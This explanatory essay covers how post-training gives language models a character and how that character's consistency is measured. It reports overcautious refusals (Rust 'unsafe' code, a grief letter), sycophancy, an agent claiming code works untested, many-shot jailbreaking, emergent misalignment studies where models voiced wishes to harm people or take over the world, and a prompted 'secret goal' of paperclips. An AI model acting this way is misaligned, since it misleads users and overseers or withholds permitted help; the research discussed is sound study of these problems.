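# How post-training gives language models a character, and how consistent that character is

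## How post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers build assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude in two phases. In pre-training, they train the model to predict the next token in an enormous body of web pages, books and code, which produces a base model. Post-training is all the later training that shapes how the assistant behaves. It teaches the model to answer questions and follow instructions, and it also shapes the assistant's character, meaning the lasting pattern in its manner, tendencies and expressed values, as distinct from its abilities.

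### What a base model does with a question

A model trained only to predict the next token may continue a question instead of answering it. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of researcher Nathan Lambert's online textbook, the RLHF Book, gives the example of a base model that reads "What is the capital of France?" and continues with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because a list of quiz questions is a plausible continuation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives real examples from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model. Asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments. Asked what a list does in a piece of code, it wrote four multiple-choice options and stopped, although it answered that question in about half of its other tries.

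Base models often still contain the relevant knowledge. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert prompted a much stronger base model, Llama 3.1 405B, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave the right name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

Suppose a user pastes in two lines of verse, "The leaves fall down, the leaves fall down, / and I am sad in my sad town", and asks for an opinion. A base model might continue with a second verse, a forum reply ("beautiful, thanks for sharing"), a workshop tutor's complaint that "sad" appears twice, or a school worksheet that tells the reader to underline the repetition. Any of these could plausibly follow those lines on a web page, and running the model again might produce a different one.

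This range of voices comes from the prediction task. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model can only predict how a speech by Barack Obama continues if it has captured something of how Obama speaks, and that predicting a forum thread requires modeling the goals and writing styles of everyone in it. They give the example of a story, completed by a base model, in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. The model has to keep track of what each of them wants for the plot to make sense. A persona is any character that a model can write as, and a base model has a great many personas but no settled one.

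### Prompting an assistant into being

The simplest way to get an assistant out of a base model is to write the opening of a document in which an assistant is already at work and let the model continue it. This leaves the model itself unchanged. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company Anthropic, used fourteen fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which the assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers had written them without much design. The user's real question followed as the next turn. When the model finished its reply and began a new turn with "Human:", the software stopped it.

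The fourteen conversations gave the model a character to imitate as well as a format. None of them showed the assistant refusing a request, yet the authors found that the prompted models often steered away from harmful requests, which they attributed to the "personality" the prompt conveyed. Given the poem about the leaves, a model continuing this document would probably offer polite and fairly useful comments, because the assistant behaves that way in the earlier conversations.

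A prompt of that length takes up space and computation every time someone uses the model. Askell and colleagues therefore trained the model to make the same predictions without the prompt that the original made with it, a technique they called context distillation. Training on the text of the prompt would have a different effect. For example, a model that has just read the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts 64 next, but training on that list would not teach it to begin a new text with 64. Distillation preserves the effect of having just read the prompt. Human raters preferred the prompted model to the distilled one only about 53% of the time.

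### The chat format and the system prompt

Current assistants still work by continuing a document, but the document now has a fixed format. A chat template wraps each message in special marker tokens and labels it with a role, usually system, user or assistant. After the user's message, the software adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model then generates text until it produces an end marker, and the user sees only the text between the two markers.

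A base model has to learn this form. According to the documentation of PyTorch, a software library for machine learning, the special tokens in the base version of Llama 3 are still untrained. In a small exercise in Lambert's textbook, a base model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, that make up a model) at first rambles, repeats the prompt and garbles the role markers. After a few hundred steps of training on example dialogues, it answers the same prompts concisely and stops.

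The system role holds the system prompt, a message at the start of the conversation where a developer can supply the date, set rules or assign the model a character. RLHF Book gives the example of a chatbot that must always talk like a pirate. The instruction "You are a strict poetry editor" would get the leaves poem a harsher reading, but only in that conversation, because a system prompt doesn't change the model's weights. Training gives the model its default persona, the character it shows when no instruction asks for another.

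### Training on example answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers, token by token. It uses the same procedure as pre-training on different text, except that developers usually don't score the model on the user's words, so it learns to write replies rather than questions. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's assistant built from GPT-3, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write and judge answers, and the SFT stage used about 13,000 prompts.

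A contractor responding to the poem might write that the repeated opening has a nice falling rhythm, that the second "sad" weakens the line, and that one concrete detail of the town would be more effective. Training on this reply makes it and similar replies more probable. If the contractor always opens with a compliment, the model learns to compliment as well as advise. The example doesn't show which other replies would have been worse.

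Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so developers often keep the original weights fixed and train a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter. A number called the rank sets the adapter's size. An adapter trained on a few hundred blunt critiques would make the model blunt about the leaves poem, and removing the adapter would restore the model's earlier manner. Adapters work with SFT and with the methods below.

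### Training on judgments

Most people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one, and preference training uses such judgments. In its classic form, it begins with a reward model, a second language model altered to read a prompt and an answer and return a single number. Ouyang and colleagues had a few dozen contractors rank between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and trained the reward model to give the higher-ranked answer the higher number. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the number reflects their average taste and hides considerable disagreement.

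In the next stage, the assistant answers more prompts, the reward model scores its answers, and a reinforcement learning (RL) algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from moving too far from its SFT version. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

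Suppose the raters compared "What a moving poem!" with the reply about the second "sad". If they tended to pick the candid reply, candid replies will score highly from then on. If they tended to pick the gushing one, praise will score highly instead, and RL will reinforce flattering phrases that no contractor ever wrote.

One of InstructGPT's traits seems to have arisen this way. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that the result couldn't be predicted accurately and listed the unknown factors. Ouyang and colleagues suspected the cause was their own guidance, which told raters to reward humility about what one knows, but they ran no experiment to confirm it. A more famous case came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, with training on users' thumbs-up ratings. Lambert recounts in *An Introduction to Character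 Training* that the model began to praise everything and encourage bad ideas, and that OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

Two later methods simplify this process. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) removed both the separate reward model and the RL stage. The method, DPO, takes pairs of answers and directly raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. It usually uses a fixed collection of pairs, so the model doesn't have to generate new answers during training. If the rater chose the candid reply to the poem, DPO would make that reply more probable relative to the other. On models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue.

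Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps RL but drops the extra network that the older algorithm used to estimate how good an answer should be. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced it for mathematics. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, 64 in that paper, and training uses each answer's score only relative to the group's average. A reply to the poem that scores 6 becomes more likely if the group averages 5, and less likely if it averages 7.

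GRPO still needs a source of scores. In mathematics and programming, a checker can often provide them by comparing the final result with a known answer or running the code. This is called RL with verifiable rewards. No such checker exists for an opinion about a poem, so a developer who wants to shape a model's manner with GRPO needs a reward model or another language model acting as judge.

### Written principles in place of raters

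The judge can also follow a written list of principles. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to the list, then uses the list to decide which of two answers is better. These judgements replace human ratings in preference training. The list is called a constitution, a term that now covers any written description of the character or principles a model is trained to follow.

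The early constitutions dealt largely with harm and honesty. With Claude 3, Anthropic applied the technique to personality, and *Claude's Character* (2024) named the new stage character training. The company wrote traits in the first person, had Claude rank its own replies by how well they fitted the traits, and trained a preference model on the rankings. One of the traits reads "I don't just say what I think [people] want to hear". A judge applying it to the poem should rank the remark about the second "sad" above "What a moving poem!", even if a tired contractor might have chosen the praise. Researchers still write the traits and check by hand how each one changes the model. Anthropic has since moved to a much longer document, *Claude's Constitution*, which it treats as the final authority on the character it wants.

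### Stages in a chain

Developers rarely use one of these methods alone. InstructGPT used demonstrations, then a reward model, then RL. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, starts with SFT on about a million examples, continues with about a million preference pairs, and ends with RL on about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek-R1, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, was trained by alternating SFT and RL. The first round was SFT on reasoning samples, followed by a long RL run. The second was SFT on about 800,000 samples, most of them reasoning problems, followed by an RL stage that mixed checkable problems with general preferences.

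In 2026, several developers divided post-training among specialist models. According to Lambert, they first train one model with SFT, then turn separate copies of it into specialists through further SFT and heavy RL, and finally train a single model to learn from all the specialists at once. Kimi K3 learned from nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 from more than ten.

Post-training has also grown in scale. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described its training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had, on the grounds that the procedure used less than 2% of the computation and data of pre-training. DeepSeek-R1's post-training took about 5% of its total computation, and Lambert expects the share to keep growing, which makes unlocking alone a less convincing description of the largest runs. The developers of the leading assistants do not publish their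 full training recipes, so an outsider who notices that an assistant is gentle with bad poems usually cannot tell whether this came from the example answers, the raters, a written trait or a specialist teacher.

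## What counts as character, and what counts as consistency

Character is a lasting pattern, so one gentle reply is weak evidence that an assistant has a gentle character. The same assistant may be harsh about the next bad poem it reads. Many replies in many situations give better evidence.

Each tendency in that pattern is the probability of a type of response in a type of situation. For example, if users ask for an opinion on a poem with an obvious flaw, and the model mentions the flaw in 90 out of 100 such conversations, it has a strong tendency towards candour in that situation. Expressed values are also tendencies. A model values honesty over comfort, in this sense, if it usually chooses honesty when it can't provide both. Voice, the surface part of character, also consists of tendencies, such as how often a model opens with a compliment or writes in bullet points. The definition doesn't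 require the model to feel anything, so a "warm" model is one whose replies readers would call warm.

### Ability, roles and rules

A model's character is what it does when nobody pushes it in a particular direction, while its ability is what it can do when a prompt brings out its best. Suppose a model praises a poem about falling leaves that uses the word "sad" twice. If the user then asks for the poem's weakest point and the model picks out the second "sad", it was able to criticise the poem but tended not to unless asked. If it still finds nothing wrong, the praise may come from poor reading rather than flattery.

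The simplest way to check whether a trait depends on an instruction is to remove the instruction. A chatbot told to talk like a pirate goes back to its default persona's voice once the developer deletes that line from the system prompt.

Rules are harder to separate from character, because developers train models to follow many of them. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models requests that forced a choice between two values. In one, a user wanted instructions for building self-defence tools. All five OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a firearm from household items. Some also suggested other ways of staying safe, while others only refused. An automated check rated every reply as compliant with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The rule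 explains why all five refused, but the models still differed in how they treated the user.

Some of an assistant's caution comes from outside the model. When Claude 4 Opus refused to draw up a study plan for synthetic biology, Zhang and colleagues attributed the refusal to a classifier, a separate program that screens for biological risks. The assistant would seem overcautious to a user, but the model might have helped without the classifier.

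When training has given a model a rule, unusual cases can show how broadly the resulting tendency applies. One request in the study was for code using "unsafe" types in Rust, a programming language in which "unsafe" is an ordinary technical term. The larger models refused and the smaller ones wrote the code. No sensible rule forbids such code, so the word seems to have triggered a general wariness in the larger models.

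### Five kinds of consistency

Whether a character counts as consistent depends on what changes between one observation and the next.

The smallest change is to run the same prompt again. Replies still differ because the model chooses each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. A trait is consistent across repeated samples if it stays about the same from one reply to the next.

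A model's character is consistent across rewordings if it stays the same when the phrasing of a question changes but the substance doesn't. AA-Symmetry, a benchmark from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, checks whether a model makes the same decision when the options are reordered or reworded, or when the question is negated. When the question is negated, a consistent model has to reverse its literal answer, from "yes, publish this poem" to "no, don't reject it".

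Consistency across turns is consistency within a single conversation. A model may defend its criticism of a poem when the poet first objects but abandon it at the third objection. This kind of gradual departure is called drift.

Settings can differ by topic, by user or by the kind of work. In agent work, the model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, often with nobody checking each one. A model that admits its doubts in chat might, as a coding agent, report that a program works without having run it. A model that was consistent across settings would be equally frank in both.

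The last kind of consistency is between a model's description of itself and its behaviour. A model that calls itself candid but praises every poem, good or bad, is inconsistent in this sense, even if its self-description and its praise never change.

A model can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, it might repeat an answer word for word across a hundred samples but reverse it when the order of the options changes. A consistent character can also reply differently in different situations, just as a kind person speaks differently at a funeral and at a birthday party, so a test has to specify what should stay constant.

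### A flatterer and a villain

Suppose one user posts the leaves poem and calls it a masterpiece, and another posts it and calls it a failure. A flattering model agrees with both. Its opinions of the poem are inconsistent, but its character is consistent because it tends to agree with the user either way.

A test for flattery has to measure whether a model agrees with the user rather than which opinion it gives. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested this using moral dilemmas with no objectively correct answer. The model first answered a dilemma on its own. The researchers then gave it the same dilemma, preceded by a user's opposing opinion, and recorded whether it switched sides.

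We should fix a description of a model's behaviour before checking whether it predicts new replies. Otherwise, a clever enough description could make any behaviour count as consistent, even random verdicts, which could be called "consistently random". "Agrees with the user" predicts what the flatterer will tell a third user who finds the poem mediocre, whereas "random" doesn't predict any particular reply.

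How often a model flatters people in real conversations also depends on the subject. Anthropic studied conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, and the programmer Simon Willison quotes the results on his blog. An automatic classifier looked for signs of sycophancy, the usual technical term for flattery, such as praise out of proportion to an idea's merit or giving way when challenged. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A general label such as "flattering" or "candid" would leave out this variation, so an accurate description of the trait has to include the subjects in which it appears.

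Suppose a playwright asks a model to speak as a landlord who enjoys evicting families, and the model writes convincingly cruel lines. The cruelty belongs to a persona the user requested, so it shows that the model can write cruelty and will play this part on request. It would be evidence of a cruel character only if it appeared where nobody had asked for it. That would happen if the playwright stopped the role-play to ask for help with a real eviction notice and the model answered with the landlord's contempt.

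Willingness to take on a role is part of the default persona, and it varies between models. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a user grieving for their father asked for a letter in his voice, with his nickname for the user and his favourite sayings. Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined. According to the reply printed in the paper, such a letter might blur important boundaries during grief. Zhang and colleagues list this as a possible case of excessive caution, since other models treated similar requests as harmless.

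A harder case is a product whose system prompt always has the model play the villain. Its users see only the villain, so for practical purposes that is the assistant's character to them. But only training the villain into the weights would change the model's default persona.

### Three models with the same average warmth

A model's average score for a trait can hide most of what matters about its consistency. Imagine that a judge scores three models for warmth from 0 to 10. Each model replies three times to a user with a poem, a user with a tax question and a user with broken code. The scores below are invented.

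| Model | Poem | Tax question | Broken code | Average | Variance between contexts | Variance within contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 6, 7, 8 | 5, 6, 7 | 4, 5, 6 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Birch | 8, 9, 10 | 5, 6, 7 | 2, 3, 4 | 6 | 6.00 | 0.67 |
| Cedar | 2, 6, 10 | 3, 7, 8 | 4, 5, 9 | 6 | 0.00 | 6.67 |

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Birch's variance between contexts is the variance of its three context averages, 9, 6 and 3. Their squared distances from the overall average of 6 are 9, 0 and 9, which average 6. Its variance within contexts uses each score's distance from the average for its own context. The three poem scores lie 1, 0 and 1 away from 9, so their variance is 2/3, or about 0.67, and the other two contexts give the same figure. Because each context has the same number of samples, the two variances add up to the variance of all nine scores.

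Ash is steady. Birch varies widely between contexts, very warm towards poets and cold towards programmers, but someone who knows the context can predict its manner well. Cedar has the same average in every context but is unpredictable within each. Birch and Cedar received the same nine scores, the whole numbers from 2 to 10, in a different arrangement. Their overall averages and variances are therefore identical, and a reader given only those two figures could not tell them apart.

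The arithmetic can't show whether Birch has a fault, because its developer may want a brisk manner for broken code and a gentle one for poems. Three samples are also very few, so some of Ash's small variance between contexts could be due to chance. A real test needs more samples per context. The same method can measure consistency across rewordings or conversation turns by using those in place of contexts.

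### What models report about themselves

The easiest way to measure character is to give the model a personality questionnaire. Most studies use tests of the Big Five, the traits psychologists commonly use to describe people: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The model rates how well statements about these traits describe it.

Han and colleagues gave a Big Five questionnaire and one on self-control to six small base models and their post-trained versions. Each model answered every item 27 times, with three repeats for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures. The post-trained models rated themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic than the base models. Post-training also made the self-ratings vary less across samples and prompts, by about 40% on the Big Five and 45% on self-control.

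The researchers then tested whether the self-descriptions predicted behaviour. They gave twelve post-trained models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, tasks adapted from psychology. The models decided how many cards to turn over in a gambling game, paired names from different social groups with good or bad words, and stated how confident they were in factual answers. They also took the sycophancy test with the moral dilemmas. Only about 24% of the links between a self-reported trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction psychologists find in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

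Larger models did somewhat better. The share of links in the human direction was between 43% and 50% for the smaller Llama and Qwen models, 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 68% for GPT-4o. Only Qwen3 235B, at 82%, was clearly above chance. All of these models are more than a year old, and the study left out reasoning models.

In a further experiment, the researchers told models to be agreeable. This reliably changed how agreeable the models said they were, but had little effect on whether they gave in to the user. The researchers measured this by trying to infer from a model's scores whether it had received the instruction. A rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the model had been instructed by about 50. The same rise in sycophancy left the odds almost unchanged, although the result varied somewhat with the wording of the instruction.

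The study has weak points. Agreeable people may conform more than others, but an agreeable assistant has no obvious reason to do the same, so the direction of the relationship in humans is a debatable standard. The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each language model. If a post-trained model describes itself almost identically every time, there is little variation to predict anything from. The confidence task depends on ability as well as honesty, because a model can misjudge what it knows without any tendency to mislead.

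Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, addressed the objection about human standards with a questionnaire on habits peculiar to language models, such as refusing too much or adding unwanted disclaimers. Contreras gave its 300 items 30 times each to 25 models from 17 developers. The answers fell into five groups, and answers within a group agreed closely, with a reliability of at least 0.93 out of 1. The gap between self-report and behaviour remained, so borrowed human concepts can't be the whole explanation, and a questionnaire can be very reliable without predicting what a model does.

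One likely reason for the gap is that models describe themselves flatteringly. Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025) reports that models taking personality surveys tend to give answers that make them look likable, as people do. Post-training may well encourage this, since contractors and written principles favour pleasant self-descriptions as well as pleasant behaviour. A model can learn to write "I value honesty" from examples of that sentence, while its tendency to criticise poems comes from different examples.

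Some of the evidence is more positive. Gates Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) describes the first scientifically validated framework for testing chatbots' personality, although its developers showed that users can manipulate the results. In November 2026, Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* reported on psychologists who compared the self-descriptions of seven models with those of 70 people. The models described themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than the people did, and the texts they wrote also showed characteristic traits. Questionnaires may therefore be a better guide to a model's voice than to its decisions. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) criticises Big Five testing of language models and notes that people already use the results to support claims about governance.

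*Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (Prama, Beauregard and colleagues, September 2026) compared models with fictional characters instead of using the Big Five. In the study, 22 models rated their own typical behaviour from 0 to 100 on 464 pairs of opposites, such as "obedient" and "rebellious", and these ratings were compared with the public's ratings of 2,000 fictional characters. Closed models such as Claude and GPT-5 most resembled characters like Data, the android in *Star Trek*, and Janet, the artificial helper in *The Good Place*. Open models gave noisier and sometimes contradictory descriptions of themselves, and their closest matches included Theon Greyjoy from *Game of Thrones*.

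The researchers also compared these self-portraits with developers' documents and with known failures. They argue that invented facts undermine the models' claims to precision, that sycophancy complicates their claims to kindness, and that failures in agent work contradict their claims to obedience. But inventing facts is partly a failure of ability, and two of the most common descriptions in the developers' documents, "knowledgeable" and "competent", aren't about character. Each rating also came from a single sample at a temperature of 1.0, so some of the noise in the open models' profiles could be Cedar's kind of variation, which would shrink if the researchers averaged many samples.

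### Choices between values

Forced choices test a model's values without asking it to describe itself. Zhang and colleagues drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations. Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 wrote requests in which the two values in a pair conflict, then rewrote them so that the user leaned towards one side. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios. In one, a user who is about to present to the board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. The model has to choose between following the user's instructions and protecting the business from a bad decision.

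Twelve models answered the scenarios. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible responses from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and a model then placed each answer on the scale. Disagreement in a scenario is the standard deviation of the twelve scores, using whichever of the two values gives the larger result. If six models score 5 and six score 2, the standard deviation is 1.5, which was the threshold for high disagreement. In a varied subset of 300,000 scenarios, at least one pair of models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000, and most of the models diverged in more than 70,000.

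The models' choices differed by developer. Zhang and colleagues sorted the values that each model expressed distinctively into 26 categories. Claude models showed "ethical responsibility" and "intellectual integrity" more often than the others did, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 showed "emotional depth" and "critical thinking", and OpenAI's models favoured efficiency and professional excellence. Models also differed by up to a factor of 4.5 in how often they showed "business effectiveness", but these differences did not follow a pattern by developer. The researchers conjecture that developers pay less attention to such values in training.

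These patterns are better evidence of character than a questionnaire, because they come from answers to requests. But the disagreement score uses one number per model and scenario, so it doesn't measure whether a model would make the same choice again. Two models like Cedar would often disagree by chance. The regular differences between developers suggest that chance isn't the main cause, but repeated samples would show whether it is. Claude models also wrote many of the requests, supplied the list of values and built the scales, which may make the method more sensitive to distinctions that Claude tends to draw.

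Scores like these depend on the judge, which is usually another language model. So do outside ratings of a model's traits, such as the chess-style Elo ratings that Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026) computed for 144 traits in *Same Voice, Different Lab*. To test how far judges agree, Zhang and colleagues had three models decide whether 5,000 replies complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the replies as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Their agreement was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one case, a model had declined to retell a great-grandmother's account of the Holocaust in slang and emojis. Gemini judged this a conscientious refusal, while Claude judged it a failure to help someone with their own family's text.

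A judge can do better when its question is narrower. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues divided the effects of chatbots on their users into 809 specific behaviours and had a model look for them in 48,540 simulated conversations. The judge agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, or 0.67 on a similar scale that corrects for chance agreement. The ranking of the ten models still changed with the age of the simulated user and the weight given to each behaviour.

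## Whether post-training selects a character or builds one

A base model can already write as many personas, so post-training may only need to pick one and refine it. It may also create tendencies that no persona in the base model had. The more post-training selects rather than builds, the more developers can predict about an assistant from what they know of people and fictional characters.

### The persona selection model

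In February 2026, Marks and colleagues coined the name "persona selection model" for the view that post-training selects a character. They credit the idea to earlier writers and set it out in four premises.

The first premise is that pre-training teaches a model a distribution over personas, meaning a large set of characters with a probability for each. Given the opening of a dialogue between a user and an assistant, the model implicitly assigns probabilities to different kinds of assistant, such as helpful, rude or manipulative ones. The second premise is that each post-training example is evidence about which character the assistant is. If an example shows the assistant telling a poet that the second "sad" weakens the line, candid characters become more probable and flatterers less probable.

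The third premise is that training still produces a distribution, only a narrower one, so chance and the content of a conversation can bring out different versions of the character. The fourth is that this character, which Marks and colleagues call the Assistant, largely determines what the finished product does, so asking what the Assistant would do helps predict a reply.

Marks and colleagues also acknowledge that post-training can teach new abilities, such as the syntax for calling a developer's tools, which no persona in the training data could have known. Nor does the Assistant have to be one coherent person in every context. Some users get a model to answer harmful requests by first showing it a long series of dialogues in which an assistant complies. On their account, the series is overwhelming evidence that the Assistant complies with everything. The model can also fall out of character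 altogether. When a user sent Claude Opus 4.5 only the placeholder "{prompt}", it continued with lines of Python, as if the conversation were part of a program.

The biggest concession is that the Assistant character may not explain everything an AI assistant does. These concessions make the view more plausible but harder to refute, because a supporter can attribute an odd reply to a lapse, an unusual context or a poor portrayal of the character.

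### Training examples as evidence

Bayes' rule makes the second premise precise. The new probability of a hypothesis (the posterior) is proportional to its old probability (the prior) multiplied by the probability of what then happened if the hypothesis is true (the likelihood). Dividing each product by the sum of all the products makes the posteriors add up to one.

Suppose a model has three guesses about what kind of programmer the Assistant is. A training example then shows the Assistant answering an ordinary request with code that has a security hole, and the Assistant doesn't mention the hole. The numbers here are invented.

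| The Assistant is | Prior | Likelihood of the insecure code | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 21.4% |
| Careless | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.027 | 64.3% |
| Malicious | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.006 | 14.3% |

Carelessness is now the best explanation, but the probability of malice has risen from 1% to about 14%. A malicious programmer is twice as likely as a careless one to write this code, so each further independent example of such code would double the odds of malice relative to carelessness. After four examples, the probability of malice would be 64%.

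Now suppose the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps to show a class what a vulnerability looks like. Careful, careless and malicious programmers would all supply it, say with probability 0.9. Multiplying the priors by 0.9 gives 0.81, 0.081 and 0.009, and dividing these by their sum, 0.9, gives back the priors. The same is true of any other likelihood that all three hypotheses share. The same code can therefore change the character a great deal or not at all, depending on the request.

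The result also depends on how strongly the code suggests malice. If careful programmers made this mistake 10% of the time, one example would raise the probability of malice to only about 5%. So training on common mistakes should harm a model's character less than training on vulnerabilities that only a saboteur would leave.

Training a language model adjusts billions of weights, not a table like this one, and the claim is only that the result resembles Bayesian updating. Marks and colleagues call the strict version of this claim "fine-tuning = conditioning" but think it is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

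### What narrow training does to the rest of the character

The best-known evidence comes from experiments much like the example. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer simple programming requests with insecure code. In conversations unrelated to programming, the model then expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases like this, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.

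Other researchers kept the insecure code but rewrote the user's message to ask for it, and the trained model no longer became broadly misaligned. This technique is called inoculation prompting. Marks and colleagues compare training on the original requests to praising a child for bullying, and training on the rewritten ones to praising a child for playing a bully in the school play.

A simpler possible explanation for emergent misalignment is that training strengthens a general tendency towards harm, without involving a character. That explanation fits inoculation prompting less well, because the harmful code stays the same. It also doesn't explain results from harmless training data. In a second study, Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, claiming, for example, that the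 United States had 38 states. They also trained a model to respond like the good Terminator of the second film. When told that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it behaved like that film's evil Terminator.

The bird names are good evidence that models infer a wider context from training examples, but that context needn't be a person. A model would make the same mistake about the number of states whether it had inferred that the text was an old document or that the Assistant was a Victorian.

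A model can also learn how a character behaves from descriptions alone. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training had included no examples of such answers.

Some habits of AI assistants are hard to explain as products of post-training. Claude Sonnet 4.5, explaining why people crave sugar, wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. In another test, researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about hiding its secret goal, and the model continued by saying the goal was to make paperclips. This is a stock example from writing about dangerous AI, and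 Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that any training had rewarded the model for giving it. The model more likely drew the paperclip goal from text it was pretrained on, as it did the blazer.

### Traces of personas inside the model

Researchers can also look for personas in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Wang and colleagues (2025) studied versions of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment, using a tool that separates activations into individual features. The feature that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, was also active on pre-training documents that quoted morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the model behave worse, and suppressing it made the model behave better. The narrow training had apparently brought out a type of character that GPT-4o had already learned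 in pre-training.

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that is associated with a trait or persona. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied when these directions first appear. They looked for four personas (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) in 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B, an open model. The checkpoints are copies of the model that its developers saved during pre-training and published.

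A base model doesn't reliably follow an instruction to be evil, so the researchers wrote text that put Alex, a character who means to cause harm, in a situation such as finding a neighbour's wallet, and had the model continue it. They did the same with a harmless Alex. A judge model discarded continuations that were incoherent or didn't show the intended trait. The persona vector was the average activation on the evil continuations minus the average on the harmless ones. To test it, the researchers added it to the activations while the model answered neutral questions and measured how much more evil the answers became.

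Working persona vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training. They may form even earlier, but the method can't find them until the model writes coherently. The evil vector reached full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while the humorous one had barely emerged by the end of pre-training. The early vectors pointed in a rather different direction from the final ones, with a similarity of about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction. Even so, the early vectors worked on the finished assistant, after it had gone through SFT, DPO and RL with verifiable rewards.

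SFT weakened only the impolite vector, which fits the polite tone of most example answers. DPO weakened the evil and sycophantic vectors, and RL weakened them only slightly more. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that most of the suppression happens during DPO and that post-training only changes how strongly the model expresses personas that pre-training has set.

The measurements support a narrower conclusion. Adding the vector had less effect after DPO, so the model had become harder to push towards evil, but this doesn't measure how often it gave evil answers without it. A direction for evil in the base model shows that the model could represent evil, which it would need to do to understand novels, but not that the Assistant was already there as a complete character.

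*Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports a similar finding for emotion. Detectors that read emotion from the activations of base models were as accurate as those for the post-trained versions, although post-training had rearranged how the models represented it. Marks and colleagues add that the direction described in *The Assistant Axis*, which tracks how strongly a model is in its default persona, also exists in base models.

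Post-training does add some new features. One comparison that Marks and colleagues cite found that less than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. Many of these concerned refusals, questions about the model's emotions, or the markers of the chat format. Marks and colleagues warn that inherited features may be easier to interpret, in which case current methods would exaggerate how much a model reuses.

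### A character that nobody had written

The word "selection" doesn't fit the earliest chatbots, because it implies that the Assistant character was already in their training data. The essay *LLMs roleplay characters* points out that this data contained plenty of fictional robots, but none that behaved the way developers wanted the Assistant to. The robots could usually do more than answer messages, and many spoke in a stiff, scientific way.

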